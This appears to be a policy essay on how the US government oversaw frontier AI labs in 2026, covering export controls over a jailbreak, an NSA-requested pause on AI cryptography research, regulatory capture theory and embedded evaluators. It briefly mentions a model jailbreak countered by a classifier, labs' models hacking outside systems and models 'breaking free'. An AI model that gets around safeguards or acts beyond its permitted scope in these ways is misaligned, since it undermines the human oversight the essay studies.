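That timing alone could explain much of the gap. Officials who believed attackers could already use Fable 5 had a reason to act within hours that they didn't have with GPT-5.6. The request was also easier for OpenAI to accept, because a short delay before release disrupts customers less than the recall of a model they already use in their work. A lab with Anthropic's stance might also have agreed to a limited preview, since Anthropic itself had chosen in April to limit the first Mythos model to selected partners.

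Earlier disputes probably mattered as well. The Pentagon dispute had soured relations with some of Trump's technology officials, and the longer Glasswing list had damaged trust among security agencies. Sacks denied that the Pentagon dispute played any part in the decision, but an administration official told Axios that "everybody" had called Anthropic a bad actor before some colleagues argued for giving it a chance. When a company with that reputation argues about a jailbreak, officials are quicker to conclude that it is stalling.

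This history partly reflects Anthropic's posture, because the lab's own choices helped create it. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's contract terms, and it told officials about the extra Glasswing partners after the administration had approved the first list. These are different kinds of behaviour, though, since a lab can stick to a principle in a contract negotiation and still clear a list of foreign customers with officials in advance.

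OpenAI also had the advantage of going second. By 24 June Altman knew that Commerce was willing to force a flagship model off the market and that arguing about the severity of a flaw had not prevented it. OpenAI's early briefings started before the order, so they cannot have been a reaction to it, but its acceptance of the limited preview may well have been. One person familiar with the dispute had predicted this effect, telling Axios that companies "will not screw with the White House" after Anthropic's experience.

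If so, OpenAI's release went smoothly partly because of the order against its rival. Officials had also gained experience by then from two weeks of working on safeguards with Anthropic, and they were already drawing up lists of trusted partners.

Another possible explanation is that the government restricted the models because of their abilities. A source told Axios that officials had intervened over GPT-5.6 because it was "Mythos-like" and that they were now treating all models of that calibre this way. On 26 June both labs had a model available only to organisations that the government had approved, although one had resisted and the other had cooperated. If so, a powerful model would have faced some restriction however its developer behaved, and cooperation could affect only how abrupt and formal the restriction was. OpenAI may also have had an easier case to make. It said that GPT-5.6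 Sol, the strongest of the new models, had found flaws in the Firefox and Chromium browsers but had not produced a complete working attack on its own.

Comparing Anthropic's behaviour before and after the order avoids some of these problems, because the lab, the models and the history are the same. On 12 June the company argued that the jailbreak was too minor to justify a recall, and received the directive. Over the next two weeks it sent technical staff to Washington, met officials daily and built a classifier to stop a behaviour it still considered low-risk. Commerce then withdrew the controls. Anthropic criticised the process in public throughout, so officials evidently did not require silence or an admission of fault.

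But the order was already in force during those two weeks, which gave Anthropic far more reason to make concessions, and security experts, allies and members of Congress were pressing the government to back down. Officials seem to have compromised too. They had reportedly first demanded safeguards that nobody could bypass, and they settled for one that blocks a known technique more than 99 per cent of the time. Anthropic's technical work probably made it easier for them to accept less, but it is unclear from the timing whether they were persuaded by that work, the outside pressure or the drawbacks of keeping the models offline.

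## What happens when an intelligence agency asks labs to pause research?

The restrictions of June 2026 affected models that customers were already using or waiting for. Later that year, the NSA asked labs to stop using their own unreleased models to look for weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that protects messages, payments and passwords. Customers would not notice this pause. The labs themselves had told the agency that their models were getting good at finding such weaknesses. The arrangement stayed private until December, and much of what the public now knows comes from unnamed sources who do not always agree.

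### From private disclosure to public warning

Most encryption on the internet relies on mathematical problems that are easy to set but very hard to solve, such as finding which two prime numbers multiply to make a very large number. A powerful quantum computer could solve these problems, so governments and companies are moving to post-quantum cryptography, which relies on different mathematics. This takes years because almost every browser, bank and connected device is affected. In June 2026 Trump signed an order to speed up the move, separate from the order on frontier models. If an AI system found a shortcut that worked on ordinary computers, much of this encryption could fail before anyone built a suitable quantum computer.

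The labs' private talks with the administration began in the summer, as VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were making much faster progress than expected on the mathematics relevant to breaking encryption. They had not broken it, but thought they plausibly could if they used enough computing power. Some leading cryptographers outside the labs also worried by October that this was possible, after OpenAI released more than 300 mathematical results from an internal model, according to The Information's *OpenAI’s Math Breakthroughs Rattle Cryptography Leaders*.

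The NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research and wanted any further research confined to a small team that would coordinate closely with the agency, according to a *New York Times* account relayed by Faisal (2026) in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*.

The government made its first public statement on 2 December, when the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director jointly announced that American companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. Eight technology companies, including all three labs, backed the government's call for a faster move to post-quantum methods. None of these announcements mentioned a pause. The *Times* reported the request for one the next day.

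In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said that while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies said they had promptly told the government and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when". They described the flaws as no immediate threat to the public and unrelated to the new post-quantum standards. They said they would not publish their methods or exact discovery dates, and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks.

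### Who paused, and when?

Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that all three labs had stopped at the NSA's request (Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*, 2026).

| Company | What it told officials | Reported pause | Public position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | It had found weaknesses while testing unreleased models | On hold since October, according to one source | Joint statement that does not mention a pause |
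| OpenAI | It had separately found weaknesses in the same way | Paused "recently", according to The Information | Same joint statement; chief executive defends the government's role |
| Google | It was making faster progress than expected | Almost at a standstill since November | Backed the 2 December warning; did not comment on the pause |

VandeHei is more cautious and says it is unclear whether every lab complied. Anthropic gave some reason for that caution on 30 November, weeks into its supposed pause, when it published research on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind some of the new post-quantum standards. It may have finished this work before it paused, or the pause may not have covered it.

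The dates also conflict. Faisal's summary of the *Times* report puts the request "in recent weeks", which is hard to reconcile with a halt at Anthropic in October unless the agency approached the labs at different times. *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research* (Wheatley, 2026) dates the pauses to October and November but says the order to halt came in the week of the public warning. The later date looks like a mistake, since the order would have had to come before the pauses.

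The press first reported the decision as OpenAI's own. The Information's *OpenAI Tells Researchers to Steer Clear of Cryptography-Breaking Math* said that Mark Chen, the chief research officer, had told staff to stop using the company's AI on problems that might break cryptography. *OpenAI Bans Crypto-Breaking Math Research, Warning a Breakthrough Could 'Melt the Internet'* (Faisal, 2026) quoted an internal message in which Chen warned that a breakthrough could "melt the internet". The NSA may have prompted the instruction, but Chen's language suggests that OpenAI's managers were worried too. OpenAI's compliance does not show how free it was to refuse, because a lab can agree with a request and still feel unable to turn it down.

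### What the early disclosure achieved

The government learned about the weaknesses before they became public. If it had found out from a published paper, it would have had to advise banks and agencies while attackers were reading the same paper. According to VandeHei, the labs' disclosures led the NSA to issue its warning sooner than even the companies expected.

The agency also published guidance telling operators of classified and military networks to find and remove several encryption methods, including some that websites commonly use, as Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds*. Anthropic and OpenAI moved up their own switch to post-quantum cryptography from several years away to the first half of 2027. Google and Mozilla also sped up their plans. Some of this would have happened anyway under the June order, but the labs' findings probably account for much of the urgency in December.

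In the terms of Scholz's game, the labs volunteered bad news and officials responded with restraint. Commerce sent no export control letter, and officials and companies agreed on what to say. Even Anthropic cooperated, nine months after the department that houses the NSA had designated it a security risk. The labs had unusually strong reasons to agree. A research pause does not take a product away from customers, the labs' own systems depend on the encryption in question, and they remembered what Commerce had done in June to a lab that argued.

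### The costs of keeping it private

The talks stayed secret for months, while companies outside them kept buying and installing systems that relied on the weakened methods. Some of that secrecy was justified. Security researchers often give a software maker time to repair a flaw before publishing it, and naming a vulnerable algorithm would tell attackers where to look. But officials could have announced the pause and its legal basis without revealing any mathematics. The best argument against an announcement is that it would have shown rivals there was something to find.

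When officials did speak, their messages clashed. In a separate notice on 2 December, the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information, while the three-agency statement found no "immediate and widespread threat". The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) noted that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two. Both could be true, because an adversary can store encrypted secrets today and read them years later. A flaw that poses no immediate threat to bank accounts may still matter a great deal to the owner of a classified network.

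Nobody in government explained this clearly or named the affected algorithms. NIST (2026), which sets civilian encryption standards, said on 3 December that it had assessed the results reported by Anthropic and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, the independent security expert Soghoian (2026) points out that this statement seems to refer to the published lattice research, not to the private discoveries that had caused the alarm. Soghoian understands that the people who know the details have had to promise secrecy and risk losing access to further information if they speak.

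Other experts filled the gap with hints and deductions:

- Matthew Prince, whose company Cloudflare had received a briefing, advised people to assume that the two main families of current web encryption, RSA and elliptic curves, were affected.
- Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, inferred from the NSA's guidance that the discovery might be an attack on 256-bit elliptic curves that needs no quantum computer.
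- Bruce Schneier, a security writer, said that a reliable source had told him one such curve was "broken", a word that cryptographers use more loosely than most people.
- Rob Joyce, a former NSA official, thought people were reading too much into the advisories.

Bitcoin, which relies on elliptic curves, lost more than 20 per cent of its value, according to Wheatley. The White House and the two labs then coordinated their 5 December statements to calm people down, as Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) describe in *The world is not ending*. Soghoian worries more that frightened organisations will replace their encryption too quickly and break important systems.

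The pause also hurt research. One of the Reuters sources said Anthropic had lost nearly two months. The other said officials might classify the work of some non-American cryptographers, who would then be unable to read it.

The government has not publicly cited any legal authority for the request. The NSA has since sent the labs proposed rules, which would require security clearances for sensitive work, limit what commercial users can do, and give the agency a "first look" at significant findings. Reuters could not determine whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. The government often requires clearances for people doing sensitive work on its behalf, but has rarely used them to restrict theoretical science.

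The first-look proposal is also a problem because the NSA both protects American systems and breaks into foreign ones. If it hears about a flaw first, it could exploit it before helping anyone fix it. Soghoian told Reuters that outsiders never know "whether it is the sword or the shield calling the shots". In this case the agency publicly pushed for the weak methods to be dropped, which is some evidence that its defensive side prevailed. Soghoian also asks whether the agency already knew about the weaknesses, but nobody can answer that without access to classified information.

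### The NSA and unreleased models

The cryptography request seems to be part of a wider practice. VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them down. He writes that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models" and compares this to a secret regulatory regime. He broadly approves, calling the handling of the encryption findings smart and proactive.

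He does not name the models, the labs or the reasons, so the claim is hard to check, but it fits other evidence. Officials were involved customer by customer in the GPT-5.6 preview, which was more than the White House would admit in public. In August, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) described secret safety measures and lawmakers' complaints about an "ad-hoc" strategy. In September, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold models back from British testers until it was sure that American systems were secure, according to *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026).

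If VandeHei is right, the voluntary framework works differently in practice than on paper. The June order ruled out mandatory preclearance, but a lab that drops a release because the NSA objects has in effect accepted a preclearance decision that no law authorises. Such decisions may well be sound, since few civilian agencies can match the NSA's technical staff. But rivals, customers and congressional committees cannot tell whether officials apply the same standard to every lab.

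### Was a pause the right response?

The case for pausing starts with the risk of theft. According to VandeHei, some intelligence officials feared that China could steal the labs' work and use it to break encryption. A mathematical result is easier to steal than a model, because a model's weights fill a large set of files, while a new attack might fit in a few pages or in one researcher's memory. The damage would also be hard to undo, because the world cannot replace its encryption in a day, the way a company can patch a faulty program. On a podcast broadcast on 6 December, Sam Altman of OpenAI called code-breaking research a "huge national security issue" and said the government was right to decide who sees what and when.

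In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, Goldwasser (2026) supports closer coordination with security agencies and careful disclosure when a discovery threatens systems in use, but objects to slowing discovery itself. Shafi Goldwasser is a cryptographer who won the 2012 Turing Award, computing's highest honour. People trust an encryption method because experts have tried hard to break it and failed, so stopping the attempts leaves everyone less sure which methods are safe. She also doubts that anyone can keep mathematics inside one country or a handful of labs. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but many cryptographers without a commercial interest hold the same view of open testing.

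Anthropic and OpenAI cited Goldwasser in their joint statement and agreed that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. They would be unlikely to say this if they had paused such research willingly, which suggests that they complied with a request they thought partly mistaken.

The disagreement depends largely on how a rival would get the result. A pause helps if theft is the likeliest route, because rivals cannot steal a result the lab has not found. If rivals are likely to find the weaknesses themselves, a pause mostly leaves defenders with less time. One Reuters source cited estimates that Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones. Those estimates concern general ability and may not hold for this kind of mathematics. If they do, a pause would not hold off independent discovery for long enough, since even Anthropic and OpenAI may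 need until June 2027 to finish moving their own systems.

The NSA's request, as the *Times* described it, leaves room for a compromise in which a small team keeps looking for weaknesses under tight security. This would protect against theft better than ordinary lab practice and lose less time than a complete halt. It would not fully satisfy Goldwasser, because a small secret team cannot provide the independent review that she credits for the strength of modern cryptography.

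### The review system of the 1980s

The NSA had tried to slow the spread of cryptographic research before. In the late 1970s, academics began publishing work in a field that governments had largely kept to themselves. In 1977 Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee writing as a private citizen, warned an engineering society that presenting cryptography papers at an international meeting might break arms export rules. The next year, the government imposed a secrecy order on George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee who had applied for a patent on an encryption device. Officials withdrew the order after his university and the press protested. That year, Justice Department lawyers also concluded that using the export rules to stop scientists publishing their own cryptographic ideas would be unconstitutional.

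Compulsion looked unpopular and legally doubtful, so the NSA's director, Bobby Ray Inman, turned to persuasion. He argued publicly that unrestricted publication could harm national security, and asked for a dialogue with universities. In 1980 the American Council on Education convened the Public Cryptography Study Group, whose members came mainly from mathematical, computing and engineering societies.

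In February 1981 the group recommended a voluntary trial in which authors could send manuscripts to the NSA before publishing them. The agency would reply promptly and explain, as far as secrecy allowed, any changes it wanted. An advisory committee would consider disagreements, and authors and publishers would remain free to ignore the advice. Davida, a member of the group, dissented because he thought the agency had not made its case and that restraints would damage research the public needed for its own protection.

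There are few reliable figures on compliance. Some American authors sent in papers, and the agency seems to have requested changes to only a few, while others ignored the scheme. The agency could not punish those who stayed out, and it had no control over researchers abroad. New annual conferences in the United States and Europe soon made cryptography an international academic field, and someone else could publish a result that one author withheld. Inman left the agency in 1981, and the government came to rely more on export controls over encryption products. It relaxed those controls around 2000, after years of pressure from industry and a court challenge by a mathematician who wanted to publish his code.

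Xerox's response to an NSA request in 1989 is closer to the current case. Xerox gave the NSA a paper by its researcher Ralph Merkle that described new encryption methods. The agency asked Xerox not to publish it, and Xerox, which had large government contracts, agreed. A reviewer then passed a copy to the activist John Gilmore, who posted it online.

### Why labs are easier to persuade than professors

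Academics build careers on publishing, so withholding a paper hurts them immediately, while a lab can keep a result private and still sell its products. The NSA also needed the goodwill of a scattered profession in 1981, but in 2026 it could reach the most capable models by talking to three companies. All three want things from the government, and the Commerce Department can restrict their products by sending a letter.

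Secrecy can also last longer inside a lab. A good mathematician could check or rediscover a result from the 1980s with pencil and paper, given time, but a discovery that requires an unreleased model and a lot of computing power may stay out of reach until another company builds a similar model. This makes a pause more likely to work now than a publication review was then, at least for some months.

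The 2026 request also covered the research itself, whereas the review of the 1980s applied only to papers already written. The NSA has now asked labs not to make certain discoveries, or to make them only under its supervision. In 1981, an author who disagreed could go to a committee and then publish anyway. Nobody has publicly described an equivalent for a lab, or for a lab employee who believes the public should know about a flaw.

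## When does cooperation turn into capture?

A regulator and a company cooperate best when they meet often, expect to keep meeting, and allow each other some mistakes. The same conditions help the company win officials over. Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator serves those it regulates instead of the public. Ayres and Braithwaite pointed out in *Tripartism* (1991) that the usual protections against capture also damage cooperation. A government can rotate inspectors, narrow their discretion, or give one agency several industries to watch, but inspectors who keep moving on never learn which firms they can trust. CAISI's rapid turnover of directors in 2026 kept labs from building up a record with any one director, and it also gave them little time to win one over.

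### Money, information and outlook

The best-known explanation of capture is material self-interest. In *The theory of economic regulation*, the economist George Stigler (1971) argued that industries generally acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. A government can give an industry cash, keep out new competitors, hold back substitute products, or fix prices. Stigler expected industries to prefer control of entry to cash, because newcomers would claim a share of any subsidy. When he wrote, the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines, had not let any new trunk airline start since its creation in 1938.

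Stigler tested the theory on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. States where farmers owned many trucks allowed heavier ones. States where railways depended on short hauls, the business that trucks could most easily take, set lower limits. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. An essay in ProMarket criticises Stigler for overclaiming by presenting this pattern as the rule.

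Officials can also favour a firm because they depend on it for information, which even an honest agency may be unable to check. *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (Kwak, 2014) cites the legal scholar Wendy Wagner, who described how interest groups overwhelm agencies with complex submissions that the law obliges them to consider. Frontier labs hardly need to do this because they hold the model and the training records and employ most of the people who understand them. CAISI can test a model only if the lab agrees.

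Kwak focuses on a less conscious influence, which he calls cultural capture. Regulators tend to adopt the views of people they see as members of their own group, as higher in status, or as part of their social circle. In one experiment, researchers labelled people "stars" for their supposed performance on a trivia quiz, and other players then offered them more money in a bargaining game. Before the crash of 2007 to 2009, finance had this kind of prestige, and bank regulators generally took the industry's side. Regulators also heard from the industry far more often than from anyone else. The head of the US derivatives regulator said in early 2011 that probably more than 90 per cent of its 475 meetings over five months had been with large institutions or corporations.

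The same influences probably affect officials who deal with frontier labs. The labs employ famous scientists, and few people outside them can discuss a new model in detail. A government could avoid hiring anyone who has worked at a lab, as the administration reportedly did when it pushed Collin Burns out of CAISI. But it would lose many of the people best able to tell when a lab's account is wrong.

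### What would prove capture?

People often infer capture from the fact that an industry has done well out of a rule. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, think this far too easy, because every rule leaves somebody better off. They ask a critic to show three things:

- what the public interest requires, in terms specific enough that someone could prove the critic wrong
- that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest
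- that the industry set out to cause this, and did enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it

The public interest is the hardest of these to define. Carpenter suggests in ProMarket that critics could define it by the aims of statutes that Congress has passed and the courts have upheld.

Their test is strict enough to rule out a famous piece of evidence. In 1892 Richard Olney, a railway lawyer who soon became attorney general, advised a railway president not to try to abolish the commission that regulated railways. Olney predicted that the commission would come to share the railways' views and protect them from harsher laws. His letter shows only what one interested observer expected, though scholars have quoted it for decades as proof of capture.

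Carpenter and Moss also distinguish degrees of capture. Under weak capture, the public gains less from regulation than it should but is still better off than with none. Under strong capture, the public would be better off if the regulation were abolished or replaced. They also call capture "corrosive" when an industry gets officials to weaken rules or stop enforcing them. Critics of AI companies usually fear something closer to this than to Stigler's barriers to new competitors.

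The test is likely to miss real cases, as Carpenter and Moss accept. Kwak's bank regulators could sincerely believe that free markets made credit cheaper, and nobody can show how much of that belief came from the people they spent time with. Kwak later fully conceded this in *Cultural Capture in Black and White* (2016). An outsider who suspects that a lab has captured its testers will have the same trouble proving it, and failing to prove it is weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

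Ayres and Braithwaite conclude that a little capture can be useful. In their model, a captured agency gives weight α to the firm's payoff and 1 − α to its own. This makes the agency less eager to harass a firm that complies, which helps cooperation, but also less willing to punish a firm that evades.

Scholz's pollution figures show how easily the harm from capture can cancel its benefit. Harassing a compliant firm and punishing an evasive one each cut pollution by 25 more tons and cost the firm $2 million. Suppose officials value 25 tons at $1 million, and give weight α to the firm's costs and 1 − α to the pollution cut. They gain nothing from either action once 1 − α = 2α, at α = 1/3, so they stop harassing honest firms and also stop punishing cheats. Capture helps only if harassment costs firms more per ton cut than fair punishment does.

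### When officials use their discretion for themselves

Stigler noted that a state can use the same powers to help or hurt an industry. The economist Fred McChesney argued in 1987 that politicians can profit by threatening a costly measure and dropping it in return for support. Carpenter and Moss discuss a study of business licensing around the world, which concluded that strict rules mainly benefited politicians and bureaucrats. They object that the study treated regulation as either good or bad, with nothing in between.

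A critic who accuses officials of this abuse should have to meet the same standard, including proof of intent. The Pentagon dispute comes closest to meeting it, although the two courts disagreed about whether officials had punished Anthropic for its speech. The evidence about the June export controls is weaker, because Kessler gave Congress a security reason for them.

Favours are harder to trace than punishments. A lab that officials could shut out of the market with a letter has good reason, even without a threat, to praise the president, avoid awkward publications and hire people the White House likes. Officials who receive these favours then have a reason to protect the lab from its rivals, so the two abuses can reinforce each other.

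### Boeing and the 737 MAX

Aviation shows what can happen when a regulator trusts a company to do much of the checking. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let manufacturers' employees certify parts of their own aircraft on its behalf, because it has too few engineers to examine everything. From 2009 Boeing ran a unit that did this work. Boeing paid its roughly 1,500 members, and a few dozen FAA staff supervised them.

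The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled in some conditions. To compensate, Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. It relied on one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The FAA certified the aircraft in March 2017. In October 2018 a faulty sensor reading triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight, which crashed and killed all 189 people on board. An Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed in much the same way in March 2019, killing 157.

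Investigators found several things that the regulator should have known and did not:

- Boeing had made MCAS much more powerful at low speeds. The FAA officials who decided on pilot training did not know this when they agreed to leave the system out of the flight manual.
- In 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation in a simulator, and judged the result catastrophic.
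- A warning light that should have told pilots when the two sensors disagreed did not work on most of the aircraft. Boeing discovered this in 2017 and told the FAA only after the Lion Air crash.

Boeing had a commercial reason to avoid drawing attention to MCAS, because it had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off the price of each aircraft if pilots needed simulator training. According to a 2013 company record, presenting MCAS as a new function could mean more certification work and training. A Boeing engineer who represented the FAA accepted the plan to play it down. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 per cent of respondents who represented the FAA in this way reported undue pressure.

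The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) blamed "regulatory capture" at the FAA. Democratic staff wrote it, and Republicans on the committee called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. Boeing and the FAA suggested that the certification had followed the rules, which the committee took as evidence that the rules themselves had failed.

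By Carpenter and Moss's test, the committee's case is good but incomplete. The public interest is unusually clear, since the FAA's job is to keep passengers safe. FAA managers also overruled their own specialists after Boeing objected, for example on protecting the MAX's rudder cables from engine debris. That is better evidence of capture than Boeing's concealment, which doesn't show capture by itself because a regulator can be deceived while trying to do its job. However, American airlines had gone more than nine years without a major fatal crash when the Lion Air flight went down, so delegation had not made the FAA useless. That points to weak capture, though it still contributed to 346 deaths.

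The FAA's trust in Boeing lasted too long and then collapsed. After the Lion Air crash, the agency sent airlines instructions for handling the malfunction but did not name MCAS in them. Its analysts estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA still let the aircraft fly while Boeing rewrote the software. China grounded the MAX the day after the Ethiopian crash, and European regulators followed. The FAA was one of the last major regulators to ground it, on 13 March 2019.

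The FAA did not lift its grounding of the 737 MAX until 18 November 2020, about 20 months after imposing it. Foreign regulators that had usually relied on the FAA's approval carried out their own reviews. The FAA also stopped letting Boeing issue the final safety certificate for each new MAX. The grounding cost Boeing around $20 billion, and in January 2021 the company admitted that two of its pilots had misled the agency. A lab that manages what officials learn can likewise get a smooth release but face a much longer restriction later, because officials will doubt everything else it has told them.

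### Influence over AI policy

The most systematic evidence on AI predates the disputes of 2026. Wei, Ezell, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, published by RAND. The experts worried mainly that industry influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or rules that favoured some goals over others. Fifteen described companies setting the agenda, for instance by deciding which risks officials talk about. Thirteen mentioned lobbying and other advocacy, ten mentioned the influence of industry money and access on academics, and nine mentioned the companies' control of information. Seven pointed to the companies' status, which is close to Kwak's idea.

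These are experts' opinions about how influence works, and they do not show that any particular decision would have gone differently. The interviewees spoke during the Biden administration. By August 2026, the Trump administration had temporarily forced two of Anthropic's models off the market and had written a testing framework after hearing the labs' comments on a draft.

### The private testing framework

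The White House discussed that framework on 4 August 2026 with companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and some smaller firms, according to Forlini (2026), in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, describes reports that the framework covers closed models, meaning those whose developers do not publish the weights, if they are state of the art and pose a national security risk. Nolan's source said officials had not clearly defined either condition. Developers would submit models nearly ready for launch, and officials would hold them in secure environments where even the lab's own staff might have limited access.

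Smaller and open-source labs fear that the process will entrench the companies that helped shape it. The framework seems to leave out open-weight models, which anyone can download. That might help companies trying to catch up, since they would avoid a review of up to 30 days. But customers may come to prefer models that the government has checked, and companies that publish their weights do not know whether they could get that check. Leaving out open-weight models also excludes the Chinese ones that worry US officials most, which fits poorly with the framework's security purpose. Officials may, however, have seen no point in a voluntary review that Chinese developers would ignore.

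Large labs had reasons to welcome the framework. Before the meeting, OpenAI's Chris Lehane published a post calling for a "clear, credible" national framework with defined criteria and timelines (quoted in SiliconANGLE, *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private*, 2026). Stigler would have expected a leading company to support rules that its smaller rivals struggle to meet. Defined criteria would also help those rivals if they could read them, but the White House has not published the framework.

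People outside the talks cannot apply Carpenter and Moss's test to the framework, because they cannot compare its text with the aims of the June order or see which changes the labs asked for when they commented on a draft. By contrast, anyone can read the EU's Code of Practice and argue about whom it favours. Officials have good reason to classify the benchmarks, since a published test of hacking ability could help attackers. That does not explain why they should also withhold the definitions, the deadlines, the names of trusted partners and the means of appeal.

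Critics with different politics objected. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favours free markets, called the result a "de facto licensing regime". Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stricter rules, said that a rulebook known only to the companies would not work. Representative Lori Trahan wants a civilian agency to take over under a bipartisan bill called the FRONTIER Act.

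### An accord without an enforcer

On 29 September the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump ("super intelligence" is his preferred name for AI). They committed to four layers of control over frontier models (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Boeing had controls similar to most of these layers.

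| The Accord's commitment | Nearest equivalent at Boeing | What happened at Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls that monitor models' capabilities and alignment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks | Engineers who assessed the hazards of MCAS | They assumed that pilots would react to a malfunction within seconds |
| An internal team that checks the controls and makes sure problems are fixed | Employees who judged compliance on the FAA's behalf | Some knew how slowly the test pilot had reacted, and the FAA did not hear of it |
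| An independent outside auditor or evaluator | The FAA | It relied heavily on Boeing's description of the system |
| An independent board committee that receives reports from all of these | No board committee devoted to safety until after the second crash | Directors had no regular channel for safety warnings |

The comparison suggests that extra layers add little if they all depend on the same account of the product. The auditor is the Accord's best protection against this, if it can run its own tests. But each company hires its own auditor, and an auditor that wants to keep a client has a reason to be accommodating.

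The Accord creates no legal duties, though it allows that lawmakers might eventually turn its measures into law. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that the companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism" and self-policing. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called the Accord only "a start", while David Sacks, the White House adviser, presented it as the companies accepting responsibility.

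In Ayres and Braithwaite's theory, self-regulation works because the government will impose something stricter if it fails. The Super Intelligence Force has set deadlines for the companies, and Commerce could still send an export control letter. But neither the Accord nor the task force has set a penalty for missing a deadline, and Trump has resisted calls for new safety rules. On the day of the signing, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models hacked outside systems. If that is right, OpenAI already had people doing some of the work the Accord describes, but no one who could make executives act on it.

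### Giving a third party the right to watch

Ayres and Braithwaite's remedy for capture is tripartism, in which an independent public interest group watches both the regulator and the firm. The group sees everything the regulator sees, takes part when the regulator and the firm make a deal, and can take the firm to court just as the regulator can, so a captured official could no longer protect a firm by doing nothing.

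The third party does not have to attend every meeting. In the early 1980s, Australia's federation of consumer groups could send people to only about 50 of the national standards committees at a time, so it relied on the standards body to tell it when a consumer issue was coming up. The body had reason to be honest, because the federation would probably discover any concealment later and cause the body political trouble.

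Ayres and Braithwaite said their case was purely theoretical and called for people to try it. *Self-interest and responsive regulation* objects that they underestimated how subtly interest groups exert influence. A public interest group has its own donors, ambitions and friendships, and a firm may find it easier to befriend one group than a whole agency.

AI labs have started to let independent evaluators work inside them, which is the closest the industry has come to trying tripartism. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six staff at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to its employees' access. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named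 METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each agrees the scope of its work with OpenAI and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

The evaluators have much of the first power in Ayres and Braithwaite's design, access to information. METR may see more at Anthropic than any federal tester does, and it can compare two rival labs. But a lab cannot give an evaluator a place in the government's meetings or the right to enforce the law. The labs also chose the evaluators and set the terms, and no statute requires the labs to continue. Above all, the evaluators watch the company and not the regulator, so they cannot tell the public whether officials treat labs equally or what the NSA asks for in its unpublicised reviews of models.

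Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners that bank regulators station inside large banks. Kwak tells of a bank executive who, when a new consumer protection agency visited his big bank in 2010, mistook an on-site regulator for one of the visitors. The regulator corrected him, saying "I'm one of you". Evaluators who spend months in a lab's offices could come to identify with the lab in the same way. METR's right to publish gives it some protection that bank examiners lack, because readers can judge its work. Rotating its staff would add more protection, but the evaluators would know the company less well.

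### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on employees who will tell them where to look. On 9 October OpenAI announced it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

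The public evidence does not settle who is right. A company can have a legitimate rule about what staff may share with outsiders and still enforce it selectively against people who cause trouble. To tell whether OpenAI enforced its rule fairly, an outsider would need to know what the researchers sent, what the policy said at the time, and how OpenAI had treated similar breaches by employees who were not raising safety concerns.

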